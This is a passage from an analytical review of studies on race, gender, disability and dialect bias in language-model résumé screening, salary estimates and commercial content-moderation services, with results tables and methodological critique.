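| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40* | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

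GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is almost exactly the same as employers' in percentage points, but much smaller in relative terms. White names got about 2% more callbacks from the model and 9% more from employers.

No later model significantly favours White names. Nine favour Black names, seven by a margin that remains significant after correction for 14 tests. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favour women. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap, at 5.80 points. Given its callback rate of 25%, this means it advanced about 22% of the men and 28% of the women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.79. No other gap in the table gives a ratio below the four-fifths threshold.

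Gao and colleagues see OpenAI's models shifting from a bias towards White names in 2023 to a bias towards Black names in 2024, and then to neutrality in 2026. Other companies' models don't follow this pattern. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5, both from 2026, still favour Black names by more than a point.

The design isolates the effect of the name but gives the model little other information. The prompt includes the firm, job title, place and date of the posting, with no description of the work, and a bare profile listing school, degree, grades and past jobs. A full résumé contains more information, which could shrink the effect of a name or, if it includes other demographic cues, add to it. Gao and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models, so those results may not apply to employers who leave it on.

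GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same kind of profile, and the paper doesn't explain why. The gap doesn't necessarily distort the comparison within each test, but it suggests that something in the set-up changed between them. The paper also dates Claude Haiku 4.5 a year too early. Correcting the date would not affect the reversal, which rests on the contrast between GPT-3.5-turbo and all the later models, but it would leave only one model representing 2023.

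### Embedding models and White names

Two years earlier, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had found a strong bias the other way in a different kind of screener. Their paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put 120 first names on the résumés. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans.

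Wilson and Caliskan report in their later summary that the models favoured White names in 85.1% of the tests, Black names in 8.6%, and neither in the rest. They favoured women's names in only 11.1%. According to the University of Washington, where the study took place, the models never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

The 85.1% figure is the share of statistical tests in which White names had a significant advantage. It doesn't measure how large the advantage was, so it can't be compared with a callback gap of 2 points. A model that gave White names slightly more places in every test would score 100%.

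The result also depends on how common the names are. Some names appear far more often than others in the text used to train embedding models, and Black names tend to be rarer. Wilson and Caliskan tried two ways of allowing for this. One kept the difference in frequency that population sizes would produce, and the other matched the frequencies of Black and White names exactly. The choice could change which race was favored in most tests. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

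The study is good evidence that ranking résumés by embeddings can disadvantage Black men. But all three models were derived from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to how a chatbot would screen résumés in 2026.

### Scores for résumés and for teachers

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect of race depends on gender. The team's summary of the published study, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), describes about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, which five models scored from 0 to 100. Compared with White men with the same qualifications, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower.

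The penalty for Black men and the bonus for Black women nearly cancel out when an auditor looks at race alone. Averaged over men and women, the Black candidates scored only about 0.07 points below the White ones.

Differences of a third of a point on a 100-point scale can affect who advances, because many résumés score close to any plausible cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants, the model's bias would raise Black women's chances by 1.7 percentage points and White women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4. These effects are close in size to the gap among human employers. However, human employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues penalised Black women more than Black men.

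All five models favoured women. The summary is slightly inconsistent about Black men, reporting a penalty in "most models" in one place and in all five in another. The five included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so a penalty for at least some Black applicants persisted after GPT-3.5.

Gaebler and colleagues gave their eight models applications for teaching jobs, which were much longer than a profile. Each contained a résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded answers to interview questions. The model first summarised the candidate's qualifications and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, though the racial gaps were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral.

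One possible explanation was that the models were matching teachers to pupils demographically, since the Texas school district has very diverse pupils. To test this, Gaebler and colleagues replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still favoured the same groups. It also did so when it was given only the résumé, and when it gave a rating without first writing a summary.

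### When the model writes a summary

A recruiter may see only a written summary of each candidate, not a score. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million such summaries with four models. They built 1,073 résumés from the US Labor Department's standard occupation descriptions, paired them with real job postings, and put eight names on each résumé, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that judged how well the candidate suited the job. They instructed the models to leave out sensitive attributes and use neutral pronouns, and nearly all the summaries omitted the name.

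The factual sentences and the overall tone hardly changed with the name. The fourth sentence changed more, mostly in a small number of cases. In one pair that Llama wrote for a chief executive's job, the first version described the candidate as able to "direct staff", while the second mentioned "staff management" and "fiscal accountability". A classifier trained to detect how far a text presents someone as in charge scored the first 0.08 and the second 0.90, though a human reader may see less difference between them.

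Nghiem and colleagues then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score candidates from 1 to 10. When the models read the résumés directly, their scores differed systematically by race and gender. When they read only the evaluative sentence from each four-sentence summary, GPT-4o-mini showed no significant group differences and Gemma showed negligible ones, but changing the name on the original résumé changed individual decisions more often. With a cutoff of 6, the name change altered GPT-4o-mini's decision in 5.6% of comparisons when it read the full résumé, 8.8% when it read only the evaluative sentence, and 4.4% when it read the whole summary. The corresponding figures for Gemma were 2.9%, 10.2% and 4.4%.

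The researchers call this "symmetric instability", meaning that a name can change an applicant's result even though no group gains or loses on average. As they point out, an audit of group averages would miss it. But most of the instability would affect applicants regardless of their names. The researchers generated every summary twice under the same name, and of the cases in which changing the name greatly altered the fourth sentence, between 72% and 88% also varied greatly between those two runs.

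Some of the variation in wording seems to come from the name. In three of the four models, large changes in wording were more frequent between names than between repeated runs, and they were usually less likely when both names signalled the same race. But for an employer, the more urgent problem is that the model's assessment of a borderline candidate varies from one run to the next. Nghiem and colleagues suggest generating each summary twice and sending the unstable cases to a person. This would catch about three-quarters of the cases most sensitive to a name, without requiring anyone's race or gender to be known.

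### One model, contradictory results

GPT-3.5 appears in three of these studies. It favoured men and White names in Gao and colleagues' test, women over men but with Black men marked down in An and colleagues', and women and minority candidates in Gaebler and colleagues'. OpenAI released several versions under that name, which may account for part of the difference but can't account for all of it. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier hiring audits of the same version, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

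So the model's release date can't be the whole explanation, and the task probably matters at least as much. Giving a one-word verdict on a short profile differs from summarising a long application and then rating it. The cutoff matters too. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected only 9% of Gao and colleagues' candidates, so a name could affect only those near the bottom. A cutoff of 80 in An and colleagues' test rejects about 65%, so a name there affects much stronger candidates. A model could plausibly mark down Black names among weak candidates and favour them among strong ones. Nobody has tested this directly, but running one set of résumés through both formats would be an easy way to do it.

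The answer format can also change the apparent size of a bias without changing its direction. In *Fragile preferences*, when GPT-4o-mini had to choose between a man and a woman, it picked the woman 54.8% of the time, a lead of almost 10 points. When Gao and colleagues had the same model judge candidates one at a time, women led by less than 2 points. Position mattered far more than gender, as in Chen and Xiao's forced choices. The model picked the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time.

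Bias also varies with the kind of job. Wang and Wu (*JobFair*, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was worst in health care. It also depends on what the model is asked, since the models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for men. The way a prompt describes the company may also affect the results.

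The better-controlled evidence suggests that changing the name has only small effects in the newest models. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five 2026 models and found no significant bias in hiring. In Gao and colleagues' table, only one of the four 2026 models has a race gap much above one point.

### Did later training cause the reversal?

The usual explanation is that models absorb a preference for White names from pretraining text and developers then overcorrect for it. Gao and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, offer it as a hypothesis but say the cause is unclear. An and colleagues similarly suggest that human feedback and debiasing may have "overcompensated".

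The explanation has some support. The change appears in models from eight companies, all of which train their models after pretraining to give acceptable answers. The embedding models that favoured White names had mostly been trained to match texts, with little or none of that later training. Ordinary web text alone also seems unlikely to teach a model to prefer Black names.

But GPT-3.5 was also trained on human preferences, so such training can't by itself explain why later models differ from it. The training would have to have changed in some relevant way around 2024. Gaebler and colleagues' results make even that doubtful, because GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude Instant, all from 2023, already tended to favour women and minority candidates in their study. If developers did overcorrect, some did so a year before the reversal in Gao and colleagues' table.

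Gao and colleagues' results offer little support for their further claim that race and gender gaps move together across models, as they would if one kind of training shifted both. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation is about 0.31. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is −0.07, so among the later models a stronger preference for Black names did not predict the preference for women. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap and a modest gender gap, and Claude 3 Haiku has the reverse.

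To settle the question, researchers would have to test one model at several stages of its training. Several developers publish both the pretrained model and the finished one, so a researcher could give the same pairs to each. A pretrained model may not answer a question properly, but the researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If the gap between names changed sign from the pretrained model to the finished one, later training would be the cause for that model. To find out which part of that training was responsible, the researcher would have to repeat it without the suspected examples. None of the studies discussed here ran either experiment. Until someone does, I would treat overcorrection as only a reasonable guess.

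### A fault or a correction

Gao and colleagues reject bias in either direction, because a screener that favours one group "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment". Kline and colleagues explain that the US Civil Rights Act also forbids treating applicants differently by race or sex, whatever the motive, and that it protects men and White applicants too. In 2019 the federal employment regulator brought a case against a retail chain whose staff had told a man that the chain did not consider men for sales jobs.

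One argument for the tilt, though none of these studies includes it, is that a neutral screener followed by a biased recruiter still produces a biased result. Suppose a screener advances 450 of 1,000 White-named applicants and 460 of 1,000 equally qualified Black-named ones, roughly DeepSeek-V3.1's gap. A recruiter then interviews 50% of the first group and 46% of the second, which is about the human bias that Kline and colleagues measured. That gives 225 interviews to White-named applicants and 212 to Black-named ones. With a neutral screener, Black-named applicants would have received 207, so the tilt offsets about a quarter of their loss.

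The argument works for those invented numbers, but the tilts in actual models are badly suited to the purpose. Human discrimination against Black applicants is concentrated in a minority of firms, while a model applies its tilt at every firm that uses it. Employers on average contacted men and women at similar rates, so a general preference for women has no average gap to correct at that stage. The models in An and colleagues' study marked down Black men, who also face discrimination from human employers.

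Recruiters may not correct a model's bias. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose among male candidates of four races. They showed little bias without advice, but when a simulated biased AI gave them recommendations, they mirrored its bias. If recruiters behave the same way, a model's bias will carry over into who gets interviewed. An employer who wants to offset discrimination elsewhere in its hiring would do better to find and address that discrimination directly than to rely on an unintended side effect of training that varies between models.

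### From simulations to products

None of these experiments on language models tested a product that an employer can buy. A commercial screener may use one of the same models, but the vendor adds its own instructions, a method for extracting facts from the résumé, and often a cutoff or a ranking. Each of these can change a gap, as the contradictory results for GPT-3.5 show. When Wilson and Caliskan reviewed the field in 2024, they found no independent audit of a commercial résumé screener for race or gender bias. One audit done with a vendor's cooperation had found no adverse impact, but its assumptions make the result hard to generalise.

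The simulations also provide little evidence about whether the models choose good candidates. Gaebler and colleagues checked this only by informal inspection, and there is no right choice among Gao and colleagues' profiles. A screener that ignored the résumé and picked at random would pass every paired test on names. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, therefore recommends auditing hiring tools for competence as well as bias.

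The experiment by Kline and colleagues comes closest to a test of hiring systems in use, because its applications went through the companies' own websites. Outside software providers ran the application systems of 83 of the 108 firms. Differences between providers explained only about a tenth of the variation in racial gaps between firms, based on the standard deviations in the article. The article gives the figure as 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The applications went out between 2019 and 2021, before employers had chatbots to screen with. Repeating the experiment now, at firms known to use a language model and at similar firms that don't, would measure whether the whole process, including both software and recruiters, treats two names alike, which no simulation can do.

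## Résumé details that reveal a group without a name

Public-sector employers routinely remove names, gender and nationality from applications before screening them, according to Chen and Xiao. The rest of the résumé can still reveal the applicant's group through languages, clubs, awards, pronouns, phrasing and colleges. Karvonen and Marks used colleges as a cue in a 2025 test.

A language model can use such hints because it learns which words tend to occur together. A kompang is a Malay hand drum, so an applicant in Singapore who plays in a kompang ensemble is probably Malay. Weaker hints can also reveal a group when combined. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and netball is four times as common on women's résumés as on men's, yoga three times as common and volunteering with the elderly twice as common. If these cues are independent, the odds that an applicant who lists all three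 is a woman are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. Without yoga, the odds are still 8 to 1.

### Recovery, effect and justification

Three claims are easy to conflate but need separate evidence: that a model can recover an applicant's group, that its decision changes with the cue, and that the change is unjustified.

A model that correctly identifies an applicant's group when asked doesn't necessarily use that information when screening, because a screening prompt never asks about it. Researchers need a paired test to show an effect on decisions. A detail can also affect a model's output even when the model doesn't identify the group, as when OLMo-2 7B changed its answers in response to a dialect it never linked to Black writers.

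Whether a change is unjustified depends on the job. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) divide the attributes on a résumé into those relevant to a given job and those that are not. Two candidates with the same relevant attributes are equal, and a candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes plus others should rank higher. These rules are hard to dispute, but whoever runs the test must decide which attributes are relevant.

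Castleman and colleagues tested pairs of equally qualified candidates, using cues such as names and awards from a national association for professionals of a particular group. In some occupations, including software engineering, some models favoured Black and women candidates. The awards are an imperfect cue because one from a national association for White male professionals would strike many readers as odd, and a model might mark the candidate down for that reason.

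### Languages and hobbies in Singapore

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write 100 nameless résumés for real job ads in Singapore. Each candidate had small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so an added detail could raise or lower the score. The researchers then added a section of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies stereotypical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One Chinese man spoke Mandarin, led the hardware team of a robotics club, repaired electronics as a volunteer and built his own computers. One Malay woman spoke Malay, belonged to a Red Crescent youth group, served meals at youth programmes and cared for younger siblings. With five versions for each of the eight groups and one résumé without the section, each job had 41 résumés, or 4,100 in all.

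The models recovered the groups almost perfectly, with macro-F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a model both for missing members of a group and for assigning others to it. Human volunteers did equally well. However, the scores show what models can infer when pushed to guess, because the prompt told them to use stereotypes and gave the example of inferring that a rugby player who knew Italian and Spanish was probably a Caucasian man.

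Tan and colleagues also removed the cues one type at a time, always leaving languages until last. With only languages left, Gemini 3 Flash still recovered ethnicity almost perfectly. When languages were removed too, its score fell to 0.130. Because no other cues remained by then, the result shows that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that they are necessary. Gender depended on several weaker cues combined. The gender score was 0.474 with languages alone, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering as well, and 0.980 with hobbies too.

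Decisions varied much less between groups than these scores might suggest. Eighteen models compared each marked résumé with the unmarked one for the same job, with ties counted as half a win. On average, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. In jobs with a balanced workforce of men and women, Chinese versions won 64.8% of comparisons, Caucasian 60.8%, Malay 59.3% and Indian 58.0%. Every group beat the unmarked résumé, probably because extra text helps, as it did in Chen and Xiao's forced choices. It is therefore more useful to compare the groups with each other.

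When the models instead scored each résumé from 1 to 100, Tan and colleagues counted the share of jobs in which a group had at least one résumé with the top score. The share averaged about 30%, and the highest and lowest groups differed by 6.3 percentage points. Chinese men ranked highest under both methods. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the comparisons, and Malay women ranked lowest in the scoring.

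Models from different companies ranked the groups similarly, which is very unlikely to be chance. But all 18 models received the same five sets of cues for each group. If caring for younger siblings looks less impressive than building computers, every model could mark down Malay women for that hobby without reacting to their ethnicity. The cues differ in what they suggest about a candidate as well as in which group they signal. The results are therefore good evidence that the cues affect decisions, but much weaker evidence that the effect is unjustified.

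### The same question without languages

Chen and Xiao asked whether removing the language field would solve the problem. They used 31 versions of each of 20 applications for professional jobs in Sydney, and all 620 résumés listed English as the only language. The cues to background in the closing section were explicit, moderate or faint.

Nine open-weight models named the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. All nine were right every time when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. Random guessing among the five backgrounds would be right 20% of the time, so the weakest model must often have declined to answer or given a default guess. An audit that used only explicit cues would have found no difference in accuracy among the nine models.

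Candidates' groups could be recovered at a high rate from résumé details other than names, but the models gave minority and Anglo candidates almost the same scores, so the effect on decisions was close to zero.

Several differences could explain why Tan and colleagues found more. Their cues included languages and were more stereotypical, and their candidates had weaknesses, while the Sydney study's candidates met every mandatory requirement. The measure also matters, because if a model gives nearly every version 85 and one version 86, the average barely moves, but only one version has the top score. Chen and Xiao also calculated top-score rates, but with only 20 base résumés the margins of error were very wide, and the order of the groups changed from model to model. The Sydney result is good evidence against a large average effect in models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, but weak evidence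 about which candidate would rank first when scores are close.

### Gendered wording and estimated salaries

Keita and colleagues tested names and phrasing together. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés from 24 occupational categories, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

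To separate the effect of the name line (name, title and pronouns) from that of the gendered wording, the researchers put male wording under female name lines, and female wording under male ones, in 300 of the résumés. The table shows the percentage by which the male name line and the male wording each raised the estimate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Model | Recruiter: name line | Recruiter: wording | Senior expert: name line | Senior expert: wording |
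|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | +1.03* | −0.19 | +1.49* |
| DeepSeek | +1.47* | +1.03* | +0.45 | +1.51* |
| Llama | +1.33* | +2.34* | +1.99* | +1.68* |
| Mistral | +1.19* | +2.48* | +0.47 | +2.85* |

The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the name line raised it in only four. Deleting the name, title and pronouns would therefore leave much of the difference.

It is less clear whether the remaining difference is unjustified. Some of the male versions mentioned work as a senior manager or the chair of a board committee, which are good reasons to expect a higher salary. An opening adjective such as "decisive" is a much weaker reason. The experiment changed the adjectives and the leadership phrases together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The effect of the name line is easier to judge because "Mr." is not evidence of skill.

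#### Why callbacks can favour women and salaries men

Most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested called back women slightly more often than men. Differences in wording explain part of the apparent conflict with the salary test. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in callbacks, and a male name had no significant effect in the salary test. Its salary gap in favour of men came from the wording, which the callback test didn't vary. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both tests.

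The results for DeepSeek and Llama are harder to explain. Models from both families favoured women in callbacks, but when acting as recruiters in the salary test, they gave higher estimates under a male name line even when the wording was identical. The studies may have used different versions, or the models may treat the two tasks differently. An interview decision is a judgement of merit, while a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what someone would be paid. Women are still paid less than comparable men, so a model that predicts pay accurately will reproduce the gap. Later training may have pushed interview decisions towards women without changing salary estimates.

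One result fits this explanation. When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the estimate on the name alone, the gap grew in eight of ten cases, although the models still received the whole résumé. A model can infer little from a name except what people with such names usually earn. But the instruction may also have simply led the models to stereotype, and the researchers did not test why salaries and callbacks differ. A study could test this by asking the same model three questions about the same résumés: whether to interview the candidate, what the candidate would probably earn, and what the employer should offer.

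The distinction matters little to the applicant if the employer uses the estimate to set her pay, because an accurate prediction of unequal wages then leads to an unequal offer.

### Awards that lower a candidate's rank

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) took the CV of a graduate student in computer science and added four items related to disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student association. GPT-4 then ranked the expanded CV against the original for a real research job. Because the expanded CV only added to the original, it should never have ranked lower under Castleman and colleagues' rules, provided that a leadership award or a scholarship counts as relevant.

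GPT-4 ranked the CV with disability-related items first in only 15 of 60 trials. That CV came first in five of ten trials each for blindness and for disability in general, two of ten each for depression and cerebral palsy, one of ten for deafness and none of ten for autism. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's rank, so length was not the problem. GPT-4's explanations often treated the disability items as evidence of a narrow research focus or a distraction from technical work. In one explanation, GPT-4 wrote that the autism CV showed less leadership, although it listed a leadership award that the other CV lacked.

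This is unusually strong evidence of an unjustified change, but it comes from one CV, one job and one model. Ten repeats of the same comparison show that GPT-4 was consistent about that CV, but are little evidence of how it would rank others. A customised version of GPT-4, told to avoid ableist bias and apply principles of disability justice, ranked the longer CV first in 37 of 60 trials, but in only two of the ten trials involving depression.

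Later studies found similar bias. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) used the voluntary disability question found on many application forms. Among otherwise identical candidates, the models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability over both those who disclosed one and those who declined to answer. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined what six models wrote in 2,820 hiring scenarios, many of them set in India, and found more ableist content about disabled candidates. Tokenism increased sharply when those candidates were also marginalised by gender or caste. The study measured harmful language, which may or may not affect who gets the job.

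### Dialect and the jobs models suggest

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations that kept the meaning. They then measured how strongly each model linked the writer to each of 84 occupations.

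The models linked writers of African American English less strongly to jobs in general, and the jobs they did link them to were less prestigious. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most strongly linked to the dialect, and professor, psychologist and economist were among the least. The strength of a job's link to the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. GPT-4 chose adjectives such as "intelligent" and "ambitious" for African Americans when the researchers named the group, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when given only text in the dialect.

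A tweet contains no information about qualifications, so the experiment measured an association rather than a hiring decision. A full application might outweigh that association. Few people write résumés in dialect, so a screener is more likely to encounter it in the transcript of a recorded interview or in an applicant's social media posts.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tests something closer to a hiring decision, on newer models including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions in both dialects and asked 19 models whether the writer was hireable. The share of yes answers was 30.5 percentage points lower for African American English, and it was lower in every model. In a separate test with names, the same models rated Black-named people 3.1 points more hireable than White-named people.

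An audit that used only names would therefore have concluded that these models slightly favour Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected for names, because auditors check them, but not for dialect. This is plausible but untested. The models may also have treated the introductions as writing samples, since they rated the tone of the dialect versions as far less professional. A writing sample is relevant to a job that involves formal writing, but an introduction in one dialect doesn't show that its writer can't use another. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 15 constructed texts, but its direction is well supported.

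Two other studies have reused Hofmann and colleagues' method. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the same tweets, either one at a time or in pairs, for 12 stereotypical traits, and found more dialect bias when the tweets were paired. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found unfavourable associations with African Americans in all its models even when the prompt named the group, so the contrast between polite answers about race and harsh ones about dialect does not always hold.

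### When the cue is also a qualification

A second language, like the accountant's Spanish, can be both a sign of ethnicity and a useful skill. In one version of their test, Tan and colleagues added only a line listing languages to the résumé. None of the job ads required a particular language. In all four models tested, the Chinese-associated version, which usually listed English and Mandarin, had the highest win rate against the résumé without a language line. The number of languages doesn't explain this, since the Caucasian versions listed three. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points in a small Mistral model to 13.3 points in GPT-5-mini.

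The language reveals the group and changes the decision. Tan and colleagues treat the change as unjustified because the ads did not ask for Mandarin. But about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and a waiter or account manager who speaks Mandarin may serve some customers better even if the ad doesn't mention it. The researchers point out that Chinese versions of the full résumés also did best in male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations, but the gender balance of an occupation has little to do with whether Mandarin is useful in it.

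A statistical method can measure how much of a gap passes through the language, but it can't say whether that part is fair. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, split the part of a group gap that passes through the contents of a résumé as follows:

indirect effect = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

They count education and experience as qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies. This follows US law, under which an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Their model doesn't include languages, so an auditor would have to decide whether to count them as qualifications or proxies.

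Suppose a screener advances 50% of applicants who list Mandarin and 40% of those who don't, and nothing else affects its decisions. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B list Mandarin, the screener advances 48% of group A and 42% of group B. The difference in how often the groups list Mandarin accounts for the whole 6-point gap. An auditor who classes Mandarin as a qualification would count all 6 points as legitimate, while one who classes it as a proxy would count none. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own classification is only one plausible choice.

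Two further paired tests can help show whether the model treats Mandarin as a skill or as a sign that the applicant is Chinese. The first adds Mandarin to résumés for different jobs. If the model treats the language as a skill, Mandarin should raise the interview rate a lot for a service desk with Mandarin-speaking customers and hardly at all for an engineering job done only in English. The second adds Mandarin to résumés whose other details suggest either a Malay or a Chinese applicant. If the interview rate rises by 10 percentage points for the Chinese applicants and by 2 for the Malay ones, the model is not simply rewarding the language.

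A model could pass both tests and still give Mandarin too much weight. The employer has to decide how much the language matters to the job, preferably from evidence about the work, and put that in the job description before screening begins. Otherwise the model determines the weight, and applicants who don't speak Mandarin can't know that this counted against them.

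## Content moderation: speech wrongly flagged and abuse missed

A moderation system can harm a group by flagging too many acceptable posts by or about its members, or by leaving up too much of the abuse aimed at them. The false-positive rate measures the first harm and the false-negative rate measures the second. The same person can suffer both. For example, a system may remove a post in which a gay man jokes with friends by using a slur for gay men, but leave up a stranger's insult on his page that contains no slur.

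### One threshold and two errors

Many moderation services score each post from 0 to 1, and the platform flags every post above a threshold. Suppose members of a group write 100 acceptable posts containing a reclaimed slur, one they use among themselves without hostile meaning, and outsiders write 100 abusive posts about the group. The scores in this invented example are as follows.

| Score | Acceptable posts | Abusive posts |
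|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 35 | 15 |
| Above 0.6 | 25 | 65 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags 60% of the acceptable posts (the false-positive rate) and misses 20% of the abusive ones (the false-negative rate). If the platform raises the threshold to 0.6, the false-positive rate falls to 25%, but the false-negative rate rises to 35%. Changing the threshold does not make the system better at telling the two kinds of post apart. To reduce both errors, it would have to give the two kinds more clearly different scores.

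Commercial services differ widely in how they balance this trade-off. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million requests to five of them in 2024. The table gives the error rates on two of the study's four datasets. Civil Comments consists of long online comments in which the hate is mostly explicit, while posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) mostly imply it through stereotypes.

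| Service | Civil Comments: wrongly flagged | Civil Comments: missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged | SBIC: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service missed almost none of the explicit hate, but only because it flagged more than half of the acceptable content. Amazon's service wrongly flagged less acceptable content and missed less hate than Microsoft's on both datasets, so a platform can sometimes reduce both harms by switching providers. All five services missed more hate when it was implied than when it was explicit.

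Some of these errors come from the threshold alone. ToxiGen, another of the datasets, contains partly machine-written sentences with implied hate. Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable ones. Yet its scores were fairly informative, because it scored a random hateful sentence higher than a random acceptable one 82.9% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful sentences but wrongly flagged more of the acceptable ones.

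### From dialect to identity terms

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that surface features of African American English were more strongly correlated with hate speech than those of what they called White-aligned English. A model trained on such data can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of hate. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews later studies in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when it did not mention race. One study it cites found that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automated filters remove it as toxic or low-quality.

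Dialect was a minor cause of the wrong flags that Hartmann and colleagues examined by hand. They read 928 texts that the services had flagged but the datasets labelled acceptable, and attributed 1% to 7% of each service's errors to dialect, 5% to 23% to slurs, and 6% to 27% to neutral sentences that named a group. The dialect share depends on how much dialect the datasets contain, so it doesn't show how often the services flag people who write in dialect.

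To isolate the effect of naming a group, the researchers replaced 34 neutral terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding majority and compared the scores. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, while the broader LGBTQ+ label raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than the White equivalent, so the services do not penalise every minority.

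Training data are a likely cause. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral terms had been labelled hateful by annotators. A model trained on such data could be right most of the time by flagging every sentence that contains one of these terms. Google's service nearly did this with ToxiGen's sentences about Jewish people, flagging 385 of 400, though only half of the 400 were hateful.

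The same reliance on group names helps explain the missed abuse. When an insult refers to its target indirectly, or uses positive words such as "brave" or "lucky", the service has fewer cues to detect. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses that the researchers coded by hand.

### Five services and nine groups

Over-flagging also matters outside social media, because AI companies use similar filters to block text their models write. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services on about 568,000 texts. Most were comments and other short posts from older moderation datasets. The rest included summaries of films and television episodes, which stood in for stories that people might write with AI.

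They tagged the texts with nine groups and divided each group's false-positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset. A ratio of 2 means a service wrongly flags texts about a group at twice the overall rate. They compared median scores instead of flags for Google and Perspective API, so those ratios can't be converted into shares of posts removed. The table gives the worst-affected group for each service.

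| Service | Comments and short posts | Film, TV and AI-related texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Perspective API | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
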